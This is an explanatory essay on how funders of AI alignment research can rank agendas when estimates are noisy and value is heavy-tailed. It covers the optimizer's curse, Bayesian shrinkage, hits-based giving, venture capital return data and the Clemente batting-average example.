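# Hits-Based Funding and Shrinkage When the Value of Alignment Research Is Heavy-Tailed

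## What problem does a funder face when ranking alignment agendas by estimated promise?

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations pay for much of it through grants, and they usually choose among proposals by ranking them by how much good each looks likely to do. These rankings rest on guesses, and the top proposal is often there partly because somebody guessed too high. A funder can correct for this by marking high guesses down, which statisticians call shrinkage. The correction becomes contentious when a handful of proposals may hold most of the value, because marking one of those down by mistake would do the most harm.

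### Agendas, and why funders must judge them early

An agenda is a line of alignment research that a funder can support. Arb Research, a consultancy that publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, describes dozens of agendas and, for most, gives a "theory of change", a short account of how the work could make AI safer. In one agenda, researchers reverse-engineer neural networks by breaking a trained model into interacting parts, working out what each part computes, and checking by experiment that it causes the behaviour they attribute to it. If this succeeds, developers could predict how a model will act in untested situations. In another, researchers write values and rules in ordinary language, in a document known as a model spec or constitution, and train the model to follow them.

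A third comes from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Its "Scientist AI" has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should leave less room for deception or hidden aims.

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists Scientist AI among the grantees. The institute's programme drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 won funding, or about one applicant in thirteen. The institute had to choose before the research was done, because researchers need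 funding for salaries and computing time to do it.

Finishing the work also doesn't settle what it was worth. For example, Arb Research points out that monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent depends on that reasoning continuing to reflect what the model is doing, and that further training could make it inaccurate. The agenda's value therefore depends partly on what future systems are like.

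### True value, estimate and error

The true value of an agenda, *v*, is how much good it would do if a funder supported it, measured in any unit that allows comparison. The funder never observes *v* directly and has to work from the evaluator's estimate, *x*.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They described the true value as what an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power, and the estimate as what the analyst finds in practice. In their example, a $50,000 consulting study produces the estimate, while calculating the true value might cost millions.

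The gap between the estimate *x* and the true value *v* is the error, or noise. In the simplest model, the error *e* adds to the true value, so *x* = *v* + *e*. Sometimes a multiplicative error fits better. For example, an evaluator might multiply the chance that a project succeeds by the chance that developers adopt its results and by the harm this would avert. If one of these factors is three times too high, the whole estimate is three times too high.

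An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero for any given true value *v*. If many evaluators assessed the same agenda independently and without bias, their estimates would average close to *v*, though any single estimate could still be badly wrong.

### The optimizer's curse

An unbiased estimate of an agenda's promise is correct on average if the funder chose the agenda in advance, but not if the funder chose it because its estimate was the highest.

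In Smith and Winkler's basic example, an analyst separately estimates the value of three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the option is worth zero, so the average disappointment is 0.85.

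Each error has an even chance of being negative, so all three are negative only one time in eight. In the other seven cases, the highest estimate is above the true value. The largest of three standard normal draws averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.846. The top-ranked option therefore tends to turn out worse than its estimate, which Smith and Winkler called the optimizer's curse.

More options make the problem worse, but each added option matters less than the one before. In the table below, the figures for up to ten options come from Smith and Winkler. The figure for 30 comes from a standard AI textbook, as quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, and the last row extends the same calculation.

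| Number of options, all truly worth 0 | Average of the highest estimate (in standard deviations of the error) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |
| 1,000 | about 3.24 |

This result doesn't depend on the bell curve or on the options being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short general proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. They may be the same option.

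1. The disappointment from choosing A is A's estimate minus A's true value.
2. B's true value is at least as high as A's, so the disappointment is at least A's estimate minus B's true value.
3. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, so that in turn is at least B's estimate minus B's true value.
4. This last quantity is simply the error on B. B is the best option whatever the estimates turn out to be, so no selection on the estimates has taken place and the error averages zero.

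The average disappointment therefore cannot be negative, and it is zero only in special cases, such as when the evaluator always ranks the best option first.

The size of the disappointment depends on the situation, and three equal options are close to the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also tried options with true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the same standard normal errors. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The paper reported an average disappointment of 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to a fault in their simulation and corrected it to 0.54. Wider gaps between the true values reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than the paper first suggested. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, it falls to 0.07.

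Shared errors also reduce the curse. If the same mistaken assumption raises every estimate by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and the top agenda isn't there because its error was the luckiest. Agendas that depend on the same view of how AI will develop probably share errors of this kind, so a calculation that treats their errors as independent would overstate the curse.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, stresses that an optimizer can make good decisions and still forecast their results badly. A simulation by the blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, illustrates this. It ranks 30 charitable programmes whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars and whose estimation errors have a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the winner's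 estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, an overstatement of roughly a quarter. Yet the top-ranked programme was the best one in a narrow majority of runs, and usually among the best three in the rest.

So a funder choosing one agenda from a list whose estimates are equally uncertain should still pick the one with the highest estimate. But that inflated estimate misleads a funder who is deciding how much to spend on alignment, or comparing a research agenda with a better-understood use of the money. If some estimates are much less certain than others, the ranking itself can also be wrong.

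### Prior, posterior mean and shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the estimate with what the funder believed about the value of agendas in general before assessing this one. That belief, expressed as a probability distribution over true values, is called the prior. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, combines the prior with the estimate and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. The result is a new distribution for the agenda's true value, and its average is called the posterior mean. Shrinkage means replacing the estimate with the posterior mean.

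A worked case appears in *How much do you believe your results*, which imagines a government testing 2,000 health interventions. Their true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each trial adds an error with the same spread. An intervention then scores 4. The best guess at its quality is 2, because a score that high probably reflects merit and luck in equal parts. Shrinkage usually moves an estimate closer to the centre of the prior, so an intervention that scored −4 would rise to −2. (The half is particular to this case, where merit and luck vary equally; the general formula comes later.)

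The method completely removes the disappointment in the case of the three worthless options. Someone who knew in advance that such options are always worth zero would have a prior with all its weight on zero, so no estimate, however high, would move the posterior mean. More generally, Ben-Haim notes that Smith and Winkler show that choosing by posterior means removes the curse. He then asks where the probability distributions would come from. A funder of alignment research would find this hard to answer, because it has no long record of completed agendas with known values to consult. The charity evaluator GiveWell faced the same difficulty. Its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues that rough estimates of a charity's impact need a correction of this kind, but that evaluators can rarely make it well with an explicit formula.

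### Light and heavy tails

The prior in the health example was a bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare. Human height follows this pattern, and Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, puts the ratio between the tallest and shortest adult men on record at 4.8. By contrast, the ratio between the largest and smallest populations of American towns is at least 150,000.

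The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its extreme values. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as they do under the normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than that. The best-known heavy-tailed family is the power law, in which the chance of exceeding a value *v* falls in proportion to *v* to the power −α. The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.5, values above 10 are about 32 times rarer than values above 1, and values above 100 are 32 times rarer again. (Newman attaches the exponent to the probability density instead, which makes his α larger by one.)

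If the average agenda is worth 1 and values follow an exponential distribution, which is at the edge of the light-tailed class, about one agenda in 22,000 is worth more than 10, and one in 485 million is worth more than 20. Under a power law with α = 1.5 and the same average, the figures are about one in 164 and one in 465. The top 1% of agendas hold about 5.6% of the total value under the exponential and about 22% under the power law. The power-law share rises steeply as α falls towards 1, reaching about two-thirds at α = 1.1. At α = 1 or below, the average is infinite, so a sample's average depends mostly on its largest value.

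### A thousand agendas

Suppose a funder must rank 1,000 agendas, of which one is worth 100 and the rest are worth 0, and nobody knows which one is valuable. Strictly speaking, this distribution has no long tail, since nothing in it exceeds 100, but value is as concentrated as it can be because a single agenda holds all of it.

An agenda picked at random is worth 0.1 on average. An evaluator has assessed one of the thousand agendas and put its value at 100.

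The prior in this example is completely known, which is never true for a real funder. Before the assessment, this agenda had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the valuable one. Its posterior mean is now between 0 and 100, but we can't calculate it without knowing what mistakes the evaluator makes, and especially how often the evaluator would also rate a worthless agenda at 100.

Advocates of hits-based funding think a few rare successes, or hits, supply most of the value, so they accept that most grants will fail. They object that shrinking a high estimate towards the average may discard the one agenda that matters. Critics reply that evaluators' errors can be heavy-tailed too, in which case the highest estimate on a long list may deserve even less trust than ordinary shrinkage would give it.

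## What is the case for funding research that will probably fail?

The best-known case for hits-based funding is *Hits-based giving* (2016), an essay Holden Karnofsky wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy. The essay is about philanthropy in general, but Open Philanthropy also made the risks of advanced AI a high priority that year.

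### The premises

Karnofsky starts from the view that a funder should maximise the expected good it does. This is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. He compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 premature deaths. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, he treats the two as equally good.

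This example removes a reason for avoiding the risky grant but gives no reason to prefer it. The risky grant would be better if its chance of success were 11%, and worse if it were 9%. Many people would still choose the certain 500. Such caution makes sense with their own money, because a second million adds less to a person's life than the first. That reasoning is weaker for deaths prevented, since preventing the 5,000th matters as much as preventing the first.

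The case for risk rests on a second, empirical premise. Karnofsky suspects that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a small number of enormous successes account for much of the total impact and make up for many failures. He bases this on the history of philanthropy, an analogy with venture capital, and the position of foundations. Foundations have less money than governments or investors, but they don't need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide public, so they can support early, unproven ideas that might take decades to succeed.

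If both premises hold, a funder should be willing to back projects that are more than 90% likely to fail, as long as their expected value is high enough. That condition is demanding, because a project with a 5% chance of success must achieve twenty times as much, if it succeeds, as a project of the same cost that is certain to succeed. A run of failures is also weak evidence about the funder's judgement, since a funder who makes ten independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 35% chance of seeing all ten fail.

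The premises also don't favour risk in every field. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy did not then work on global health and development because GiveWell's well-tested charities were already very good and he wasn't sure that riskier projects would do better.

### The historical hits

Karnofsky's first example is the Green Revolution. In the 1940s, when few donors cared much about poverty overseas, the Rockefeller Foundation began paying agricultural scientists to breed better crops for the developing world. Karnofsky cites a Wikipedia article that credits the resulting rise in harvests with saving over a billion people from starvation.

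The second is the contraceptive pill. In the 1950s the activist Margaret Sanger had the idea and the endocrinologist Gregory Pincus had a research team, but according to Wiblin and Harris they could not proceed without a $40,000 cheque from Katharine McCormick, a biologist and women's rights activist. Karnofsky also mentions the US conservative legal movement, and notes that he chose his examples for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

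Karnofsky admits in a footnote that survivorship bias may affect his examples, since famous successes are easy to find and failed projects tend to vanish from the record. He also says that the number of failures behind each success is an open question. But he argues that the examples don't come from a huge pool. Before making their gifts, each of these donors would probably have appeared on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue.

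That reply is incomplete because it limits only the number of rival donors on each issue, and any of them could have made many failed grants. There may also be many issues on which every donor on the short list achieved nothing, and someone looking for hits wouldn't check those. Open Philanthropy drew some of its history from a casebook of 100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives since 1900, and you can't estimate a failure rate from a collection of successes.

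The size of the hits may matter more than the missing failures, though. Suppose the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit for 1% of the billion lives, or 10 million. In the 2018 interview, Karnofsky cited GiveWell's estimate that a few thousand dollars can prevent the death of one infant. At $5,000 each, preventing 10 million deaths would cost $50 billion. A foundation could therefore pay for a very large number of failed programmes and still prevent deaths for less than $5,000 each.

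However, the billion is also an estimate, and it comes from one of the most impressive entries on a list of successes, where the optimizer's curse makes overstatement likely. The cases make it believable that enormous hits occur, but they are much weaker evidence that a donor could have recognised these projects beforehand.

### The rules Karnofsky drops

Karnofsky thinks a hits-based funder should probably drop any rule that would systematically discourage the biggest successes imaginable, such as another Green Revolution. He concludes that several rules which work well elsewhere fail this test.

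So he doesn't require strong evidence before making a grant. Strong evidence usually takes a long, well-funded effort to produce, so an idea that has it has probably attracted other funders already. He also thinks that most past hits had no strong evidence directly predicting their success. He doesn't look for a high probability of success either, since justifying one usually takes strong evidence. He wants to know what experts think but won't always defer to them, partly because early work that ends up changing expert opinion could be a hit. He would still take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed with him.

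Karnofsky drops other rules too. He accepts controversy, noting that the pill was highly controversial at the time, which he thinks is why the government and other funders neglected the research. He doesn't expect staff to justify every grant fully in writing, because they might then avoid grants that are complicated to justify. He tolerates close social ties between staff and the people they fund, though he concedes that this greatly raises the risk of bias. In exchange, he wants staff to know their field deeply, search for the best counterarguments, and consider the worst plausible outcome of a grant as well as the best. He accepts that such a funder will often look overconfident and underinformed, and that there is a real risk it will be both.

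His test depends on the word "systematically", because a rule can exclude some hits and still be worth keeping if it excludes failures at a higher rate. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are hits of equal size, and has money for 100. If it chose at random, it would fund one hit on average. If it first applied an evidence rule that rejected 5 of the 10 hits and 800 of the 990 other proposals, 195 would remain, and 100 random picks from those would include about 2.6 hits on average. The funder would support more than twice as many hits with the rule as without it, even though the rule rejects half of them. But if the rule rejected 9 of the 10 hits and the same 800 others, the funder would support only about half a hit on average, which is worse than choosing at random from all the proposals.

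Karnofsky therefore needs to show that hits fail a funding rule more often than other projects do. A single example, such as a rule that would have excluded the Green Revolution, is not enough. The claim is plausible for a rule like "only fund what most experts already support", but it needs checking for each rule. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, assessed applications partly on feasibility. A strict minimum feasibility score would be a helpful filter unless the most valuable alignment agendas tend to look the least feasible, in which case it would be a mistake.

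### What venture capital returns look like

Venture capitalists invest in young companies, most of which never do well, and record their returns, so their industry is a good place to test whether hits pay for failures.

Evans's *In praise of failure* reports data from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds, on just over 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014. Around half returned less than they cost. The 6% that returned at least ten times their cost supplied 60% of total returns. If returns followed an exact power law, that share would imply a tail exponent of about 1.2. If half the investments returned nothing and the other half followed a power law, the exponent would be about 1.3. Both exponents imply a heavier tail than the 1.5 in the earlier example.

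Other datasets look similar. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, found that many venture capitalists are too optimistic in expecting a third of their investments to fail, a third to roughly break even and a third to do well. The analysis used data on over 21,000 financings compiled by the investment firm Correlation Ventures, and Levine (2019) updated it in *The Markets Are Great ... but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*. Volckmann (2025), in *A Methodology for Analyzing the Performance of Private Equity by Sector*, analysed 6,668 venture investments in information technology companies. The average deal returned 2.85 times its cost before fees and the median deal only 1.08 times, while the bottom quarter returned 0.11 times or less.

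| Data | Deals that lost money | Deals that returned 10 times their cost or more |
|---|---|---|
| Horsley Bridge, 1985–2014 (Evans) | around half | 6% |
| Correlation Ventures, decade to 2019 (Levine) | almost two thirds | under 4% |
| StepStone, IT deals, 2000–2019 (Volckmann) | under half | about 8%* |

*Volckmann counts a deal if it grew fast enough to return ten times its cost over five years, whether or not it lasted that long.

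Venture capital's reliance on hits doesn't show that accepting failure is a good way to make money. Brown, Lundblad and Volckmann (2025), in *Risk-Adjusted Performance of Private Funds*, examined 2,437 venture funds that started between 1988 and 2019. Pooling the cash flows of all the funds gives a return of 18.3% a year, but the median fund returned only 10.2%. Buyout funds, which mostly buy established companies, show no such gap, with 13.4% pooled and 14.0% for the median fund. Timing also mattered a great deal, since venture funds that started between 1991 and 1998 returned 52.0% a year as a group, while those that started in the following decade returned 6.3%.

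Venture funds are also riskier than the stock market. After adjusting for this, Brown and colleagues found that North American venture funds as a group had roughly matched public shares or done worse, depending on the method. Funds elsewhere did better. The Kauffman Foundation, a charity, reviewed its own twenty years of investing in venture funds and found that only 20 out of 100 funds beat public markets by more than 3% a year, and half of those had begun investing before 1995. Walker (2026), in *Most Venture Funds Will Underperform Public Markets*, expected most venture funds to fall short of public markets, often by a lot.

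Advocates of bold investing often cite a different pattern in the Horsley Bridge data. Evans notes that the best funds lost money on more of their deals than other funds did, but had bigger hits. a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* reports that the average hit returned around 20 times its cost in good funds and almost 70 times in great ones.

The bigger hits could be luck, because a fund that happens to own a company returning 70 times its cost will be ranked as great. Luck is a poorer explanation for the extra losses, since a fund with more winners would normally have fewer losers. The best funds probably did choose riskier deals. But riskier funds should be overrepresented at both the top and bottom of the ranking, so looking only at the top can't show that the risk raised average returns.

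Two differences make the analogy weaker for alignment. First, venture investors eventually find out what their money achieved, so a firm can see which partner backed the winners, and clients can take their money elsewhere after bad results. Funders of alignment research mostly never find out, so they can't check directly whether a few agendas supplied most of the value, and a funder with poor judgement could keep defending its failures as necessary for future hits.

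The second difference is that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas research can do harm, for instance by giving developers false confidence in an unsafe system. If a failed grant could do harm, counting failure as zero overstates the grant's expected value. Karnofsky's advice to look at the worst plausible case is partly a response to this problem.

### From an estimate to an expected value

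Karnofsky tells funders to maximise expected value, but that leaves open how to turn an evaluator's estimate into an expected value. He acknowledges that funders often cannot get a precise figure.

The expected value of an agenda given its estimate, E[*v* | *x*], is its posterior mean. A funder who maximises expected value is therefore committed to shrinking estimates, as long as they contain ordinary errors. Hits-based funding means being willing to act on the resulting expected value even when the research will most likely fail.

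The earlier example of a thousand agendas, one worth 100 and the rest nothing, shows how the two fit together. Suppose the evaluator always rates the valuable agenda at 100, but also gives that rating to 1% of the worthless ones. On average, about ten worthless agendas will share the top rating with the valuable one. An agenda rated at 100 has about a 1 in 11 chance of being the valuable one, so its posterior mean is about 9.1.

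Shrinkage has removed more than nine-tenths of the estimate, and the agenda will still probably fail. But its expected value is about 91 times that of an agenda picked at random, and it is higher than that of a project with the same cost that is certain to be worth 5. If the evaluator overrated 10% of the worthless agendas instead of 1%, the chance of success would fall to about 1% and the posterior mean to about 1. A hits-based funder should then choose the safe project.

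So a funder can accept the argument for hits-based funding and still shrink its estimates. The rules Karnofsky drops include the requirement for strong evidence, which excludes a poorly supported idea however promising it is, but they don't include shrinkage. Shrinkage lowers the idea's estimated value and may still leave it ranked first. Karnofsky has defended both hits-based funding and shrinkage, since he also wrote GiveWell's 2011 post on correcting rough estimates. The two conflict if the funder shrinks with a bad prior, such as one that assigns hits almost no probability when they are merely rare.

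Karnofsky's 5,000-deaths example also assumes that the probability is known. In practice, staff have to estimate the 10%, and their estimate may need shrinking too. If projects that staff put at 10% actually succeed 4% of the time, the risky grant prevents 200 deaths on average, and the certain one prevents two and a half times as many.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy staff had made about their grants and later marked true or false. Predictions between 0 and 10% averaged 6%, but 12% of them came true. There were just eight predictions above 90%, and only slightly more than half of them came true. About half of the 743 came true, so pulling the extreme predictions towards 50% would have made both groups more accurate. Staff usually marked their own predictions and had not yet marked many that were due, which limits the evidence.

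Shrinkage would normally lower a stated 10% chance of a research hit towards the much lower rate at which such projects succeed, because hits are rare by definition. It raises low probabilities when the outcomes are common, as in Prieto's examples, which include whether a grantee would hire staff on time and whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. These examples therefore don't show that a 10% chance of a hit is usually too low.

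Nobody knows that rate for alignment research, and there is little good evidence on how accurate forecasts of distant outcomes are. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it difficult to learn much from past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, partly because they were often too vague to judge.

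## How does standard shrinkage work, and is it unfair to an exceptional agenda?

To shrink an estimate, a funder needs to know roughly how much the true values of agendas vary and how large evaluators' errors tend to be. If both follow bell curves, the calculation is simple. Most objections to shrinkage concern this version, because it moves every estimate the same fraction of the way towards the average, whether the agenda is a mediocre one that got a lucky evaluation or the best idea in the field.

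### The formula

Suppose the true value *v* of an agenda follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance τ² (the square of the standard deviation). Suppose also that the estimate is *x* = *v* + *e*, where the error *e* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², whatever the true value is. The posterior mean then follows in five steps.

1. Before the assessment, the probability density of a true value *v* is proportional to exp(−(*v* − *m*)²/2τ²), so it falls as *v* moves away from *m*.
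2. If the true value is *v*, the density of the estimate *x* is proportional to exp(−(*x* − *v*)²/2σ²), so it falls as *v* moves away from *x*.
3. Bayes' rule multiplies these two densities, which adds their exponents. The sum is a quadratic in *v*, so the posterior is another normal distribution, with its mean at its peak.
4. At the peak the slope is zero, which requires (*v* − *m*)/τ² = (*x* − *v*)/σ².
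5. Solving for *v* gives the posterior mean, *m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The posterior mean therefore lies a fraction *w* of the way from the prior mean to the estimate. Estimates vary because agendas differ in quality and because estimates contain error. Their total variance is τ² + σ², and *w* is the share that comes from real differences in quality. In the earlier example of a government's health trials, quality and error had equal variances, so *w* is a half.

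Karnofsky's 2011 post for GiveWell describes how the website BeerAdvocate rated each beer as if it had already received ten average reviews. The site's average was 3.66 out of 5, so a beer with one five-star review would score 3.78 and a beer with a hundred would score 4.88. This is the same formula, because averaging *n* independent reviews divides the error variance by *n*. Adding ten average reviews is correct if one reviewer's error has ten times the variance of the beers' true quality. Karnofsky pointed out that the site gave no formal justification for choosing ten. He believed the site had once used a higher number, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

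The post also has charts in which the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimate is 10, and only the size of the error varies. The table shows some cases of this kind.

| Standard deviation of the error | Fraction of the estimate to believe | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 20% | 2 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | about 1% | about 0.1 |

A funder should be suspicious of some of these rows. If the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, estimates should have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the chance of an estimate as high as 10 is less than one in a trillion. A funder who received one would do better to question the prior or the evaluator's supposed accuracy than to accept the shrunken estimate of 5.

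### Why an enormous claim can count for almost nothing

Karnofsky was arguing with donors who multiplied rough guesses together and took the product literally. Some of them defended this by saying that their estimates were as likely to be too low as too high. Others cut the result by 90% or 99% to be safe. He thought that even cuts of this size were often much too small, and used the formula to show why. (Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him.)

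His extreme case is a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to harm a vast number of people unless you hand over some money. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but it involves so many people that even a tiny chance that it is real seems to justify paying. A donor who thinks the claim has a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values paying at *X*/10,000, where *X* is the good that paying would do if the claim were true. If *X* is a million, that value is 100, and the stranger can always increase *X* by threatening more people.

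Karnofsky measured value in standard deviations of the prior and set the prior mean at 0. He assumed that a rough claim of size *X* has an error with standard deviation *X*. The formula gives a posterior mean of *X*/(*X*² + 1), which peaks at 0.5 for a claim of 1, then falls to about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about a millionth for a claim of a million.

This happens because such a rough estimate is almost equally likely whether the true value is −1, 0 or 1. It therefore gives the donor hardly any reason to favor any of these values over the others, and the prior leaves practically no chance that the true value is near a million.

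Independent confirmation reduces the shrinkage. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up from later in 2011, Karnofsky considered *K* independent, equally rough estimates that all came out at *X*. The posterior mean is then *KX*/(*K* + *X*²), which is at most half the square root of *K*, or 0.5 with one estimate, 1 with four and 5 with a hundred. He concluded that when information is poor, a donor should look for new ways to check a charity's story instead of looking for charities with higher estimates. He also warned that several formal estimates of the same charity are likely to share data and assumptions, in which case they count for much less than *K* independent ones.

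All of this depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that it grows so fast and suggested the square root of *X* as one alternative. The posterior mean would then be *X*/(*X* + 1), which rises towards 1 and never falls. If the error stayed the same size, the posterior mean would rise in proportion to the claim. Karnofsky replied that only his version keeps the chance that a charity is worthless the same for every claim, which he thought was right for back-of-the-envelope estimates.

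### The objection to the normal prior

The most damaging criticism came from the researcher Carl Shulman, in a November 2011 comment on the follow-up post. Under a normal prior, about one charity in 32,000 is more than 4 standard deviations above the average, and about one in 780 billion is more than 7 above. The probability falls below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at about 21 standard deviations.

Real charities seem to go well past that point. In Karnofsky's model, the average charity is at 0 and one at the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above it. The probability of a charity at least 17 times as good as that is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Shulman had in mind projects 100 times as good, such as vaccinating people against smallpox or funding Norman Borlaug's team's work on the Green Revolution.

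Someone who held this prior could never learn that such a project had worked. However strong the evidence, a hoax or a systematic mistake would always be a more likely explanation, even decades after smallpox disappeared. Shulman thought it unreasonable to deny the evidence like this, and argued that a model is broken if it assigns a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to something that happens repeatedly in one century.

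Two days later he added a reductio. Astronomers have tracked 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause another mass extinction, for a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades. If humanity has a long and populous future, preventing extinction is enormously valuable, so work like this must be enormously cost-effective. But a normal prior all but rules out any charity being that cost-effective. Anyone who holds that prior would have to conclude, from an opinion about charities alone, that humanity is almost certainly headed for early extinction or stagnation.

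Karnofsky conceded that a normal prior over lives saved is unreasonable. He said he had used it to keep the illustration simple and that a lognormal prior seemed quite defensible. Under a lognormal prior, the logarithm of a charity's value follows a bell curve, so the formula still works, but it shrinks the logarithm of the estimate. If a charity's estimate is 10,000 times the typical value, and the prior and the error have the same spread, the median of the posterior is 100 times the typical value.

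A lognormal prior can greatly change the results of Shulman's examples, depending on its spread. David Barry, another commenter on GiveWell's blog, thought its staff assumed that one standard deviation was a factor of ten, at least among charities that treat the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. If that held for charities in general, about one in 1,900 would be at least 100 times as good as the 90th percentile. Barry guessed that a rival evaluator, Giving What We Can, assumed a factor of only about 1.8. That would lower the probability to about 10⁻²⁰, leaving the funder with nearly the same problem as in Shulman's original examples. Shulman thought a lognormal prior still had a milder form of the same fault, and Ord thought its upper tail was too thin to allow for the eradication of smallpox and the Green Revolution.

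Karnofsky also said that his broad conclusions should survive even under a power law. He thought this depended on whether the chance of doing at least *X* amount of good falls faster than *X* rises, though he admitted he hadn't proved it. A power law meets this condition when its tail exponent is above 1, as it is in the venture capital data. He is right if errors grow in proportion to claims, but if errors are normally distributed with a constant spread, a power-law prior barely shrinks a high enough estimate.

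He also gave an empirical reply, that many projects look enormously valuable in rough estimates but few turn out that way. That is a good reason to shrink large claims heavily, but it is compatible with a heavy-tailed prior, under which a few of these projects do succeed. The objection therefore refutes the use of a bell curve to describe how much good projects do, but it doesn't refute the case for shrinkage.

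### The Clemente problem

Statisticians have argued about a similar complaint for decades, using the baseball player Roberto Clemente as their example. A batting average is the share of a player's attempts that produce a hit. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris took 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict their averages for the rest of it. The 18 players averaged .265, and Clemente had the highest average, .400.

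*The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) explains the method. Efron and Morris used the James–Stein estimator, which estimates the prior's mean and variance from the 18 early averages instead of requiring someone to supply them. Over 45 attempts, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about .066. The predictions imply that the players' real abilities varied much less, with a standard deviation of about .034. The formula therefore keeps only about a fifth of the distance between each player's early average and the group average of .265.

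Shrinkage predicted that Clemente would hit .290, according to *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2026), though Efron's table gives .294. He hit .346 for the rest of the season. Across all 18 players, however, the average squared error of the unadjusted figures was 3.5 times that of the shrinkage predictions. A method can have a low total error and still do badly on unusual cases, which Efron named the Clemente problem.

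The table shows the four best early hitters and Thurman Munson, who started badly. The last column, discussed below, uses a prior with heavier tails.

| Player | First 45 attempts | Standard shrinkage | Rest of season | Shrinkage with a Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 | .314 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 | .301 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .282 | .276 | .291 |
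| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 | .282 |
| *Average of these four* | *.367* | *.284* | *.286* | *.297* |
| Munson | .178 | .245 | .316 | .238 |

Shrinkage did Clemente less harm than the story suggests. His shrunk figure was .056 too low, but his early average was almost as inaccurate, at .054 too high. Shrinkage made nearly the opposite error for Johnstone, whose prediction was .055 too high. Taken together, the predictions for the four players were almost exactly right.

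Widening the normal prior would let Clemente keep more of his lead, but *w* is the same for everyone, so the other players would keep more of their luck as well. Predicting Clemente's average exactly would take a *w* of 0.6, which would raise the prediction for Johnstone to .306 and make the total squared error for all 18 players about 60% higher than under standard shrinkage. The prior can also widen by accident when it is estimated from the data. *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) reports an experiment that made Clemente's record even better, and the James–Stein estimator then shrank all the players less.

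Pericchi and Pérez propose using a different shape of prior to shrink extreme cases less without changing the treatment of ordinary ones. Under a double exponential prior, whose tails are somewhat heavier than the normal's, the markdown levels off at a fixed amount. Under a Cauchy prior, whose tails follow a power law with α = 1, the markdown gets smaller again as the estimate moves further from the average, and eventually almost disappears.

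The Cauchy prior raised the prediction for Clemente to .314 and reduced the average squared error by 5%. All of that gain came from Clemente, and the published predictions imply that the total squared error for the other 17 players rose by about 6%. Another of the seven models did best overall, with 7% less error than standard shrinkage, but it predicted .291 for Clemente. With only 18 players and one season, these results are weak evidence that heavier tails improve predictions in general, but they do show that the shape of the prior can substantially change the prediction for an extreme case.

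The Cauchy prior made the prediction for Munson worse, even though he was the second-best hitter over the rest of the season. Heavier tails protect extreme *estimates* from shrinkage, so they wouldn't help an exceptional agenda that evaluators happened to rate poorly.

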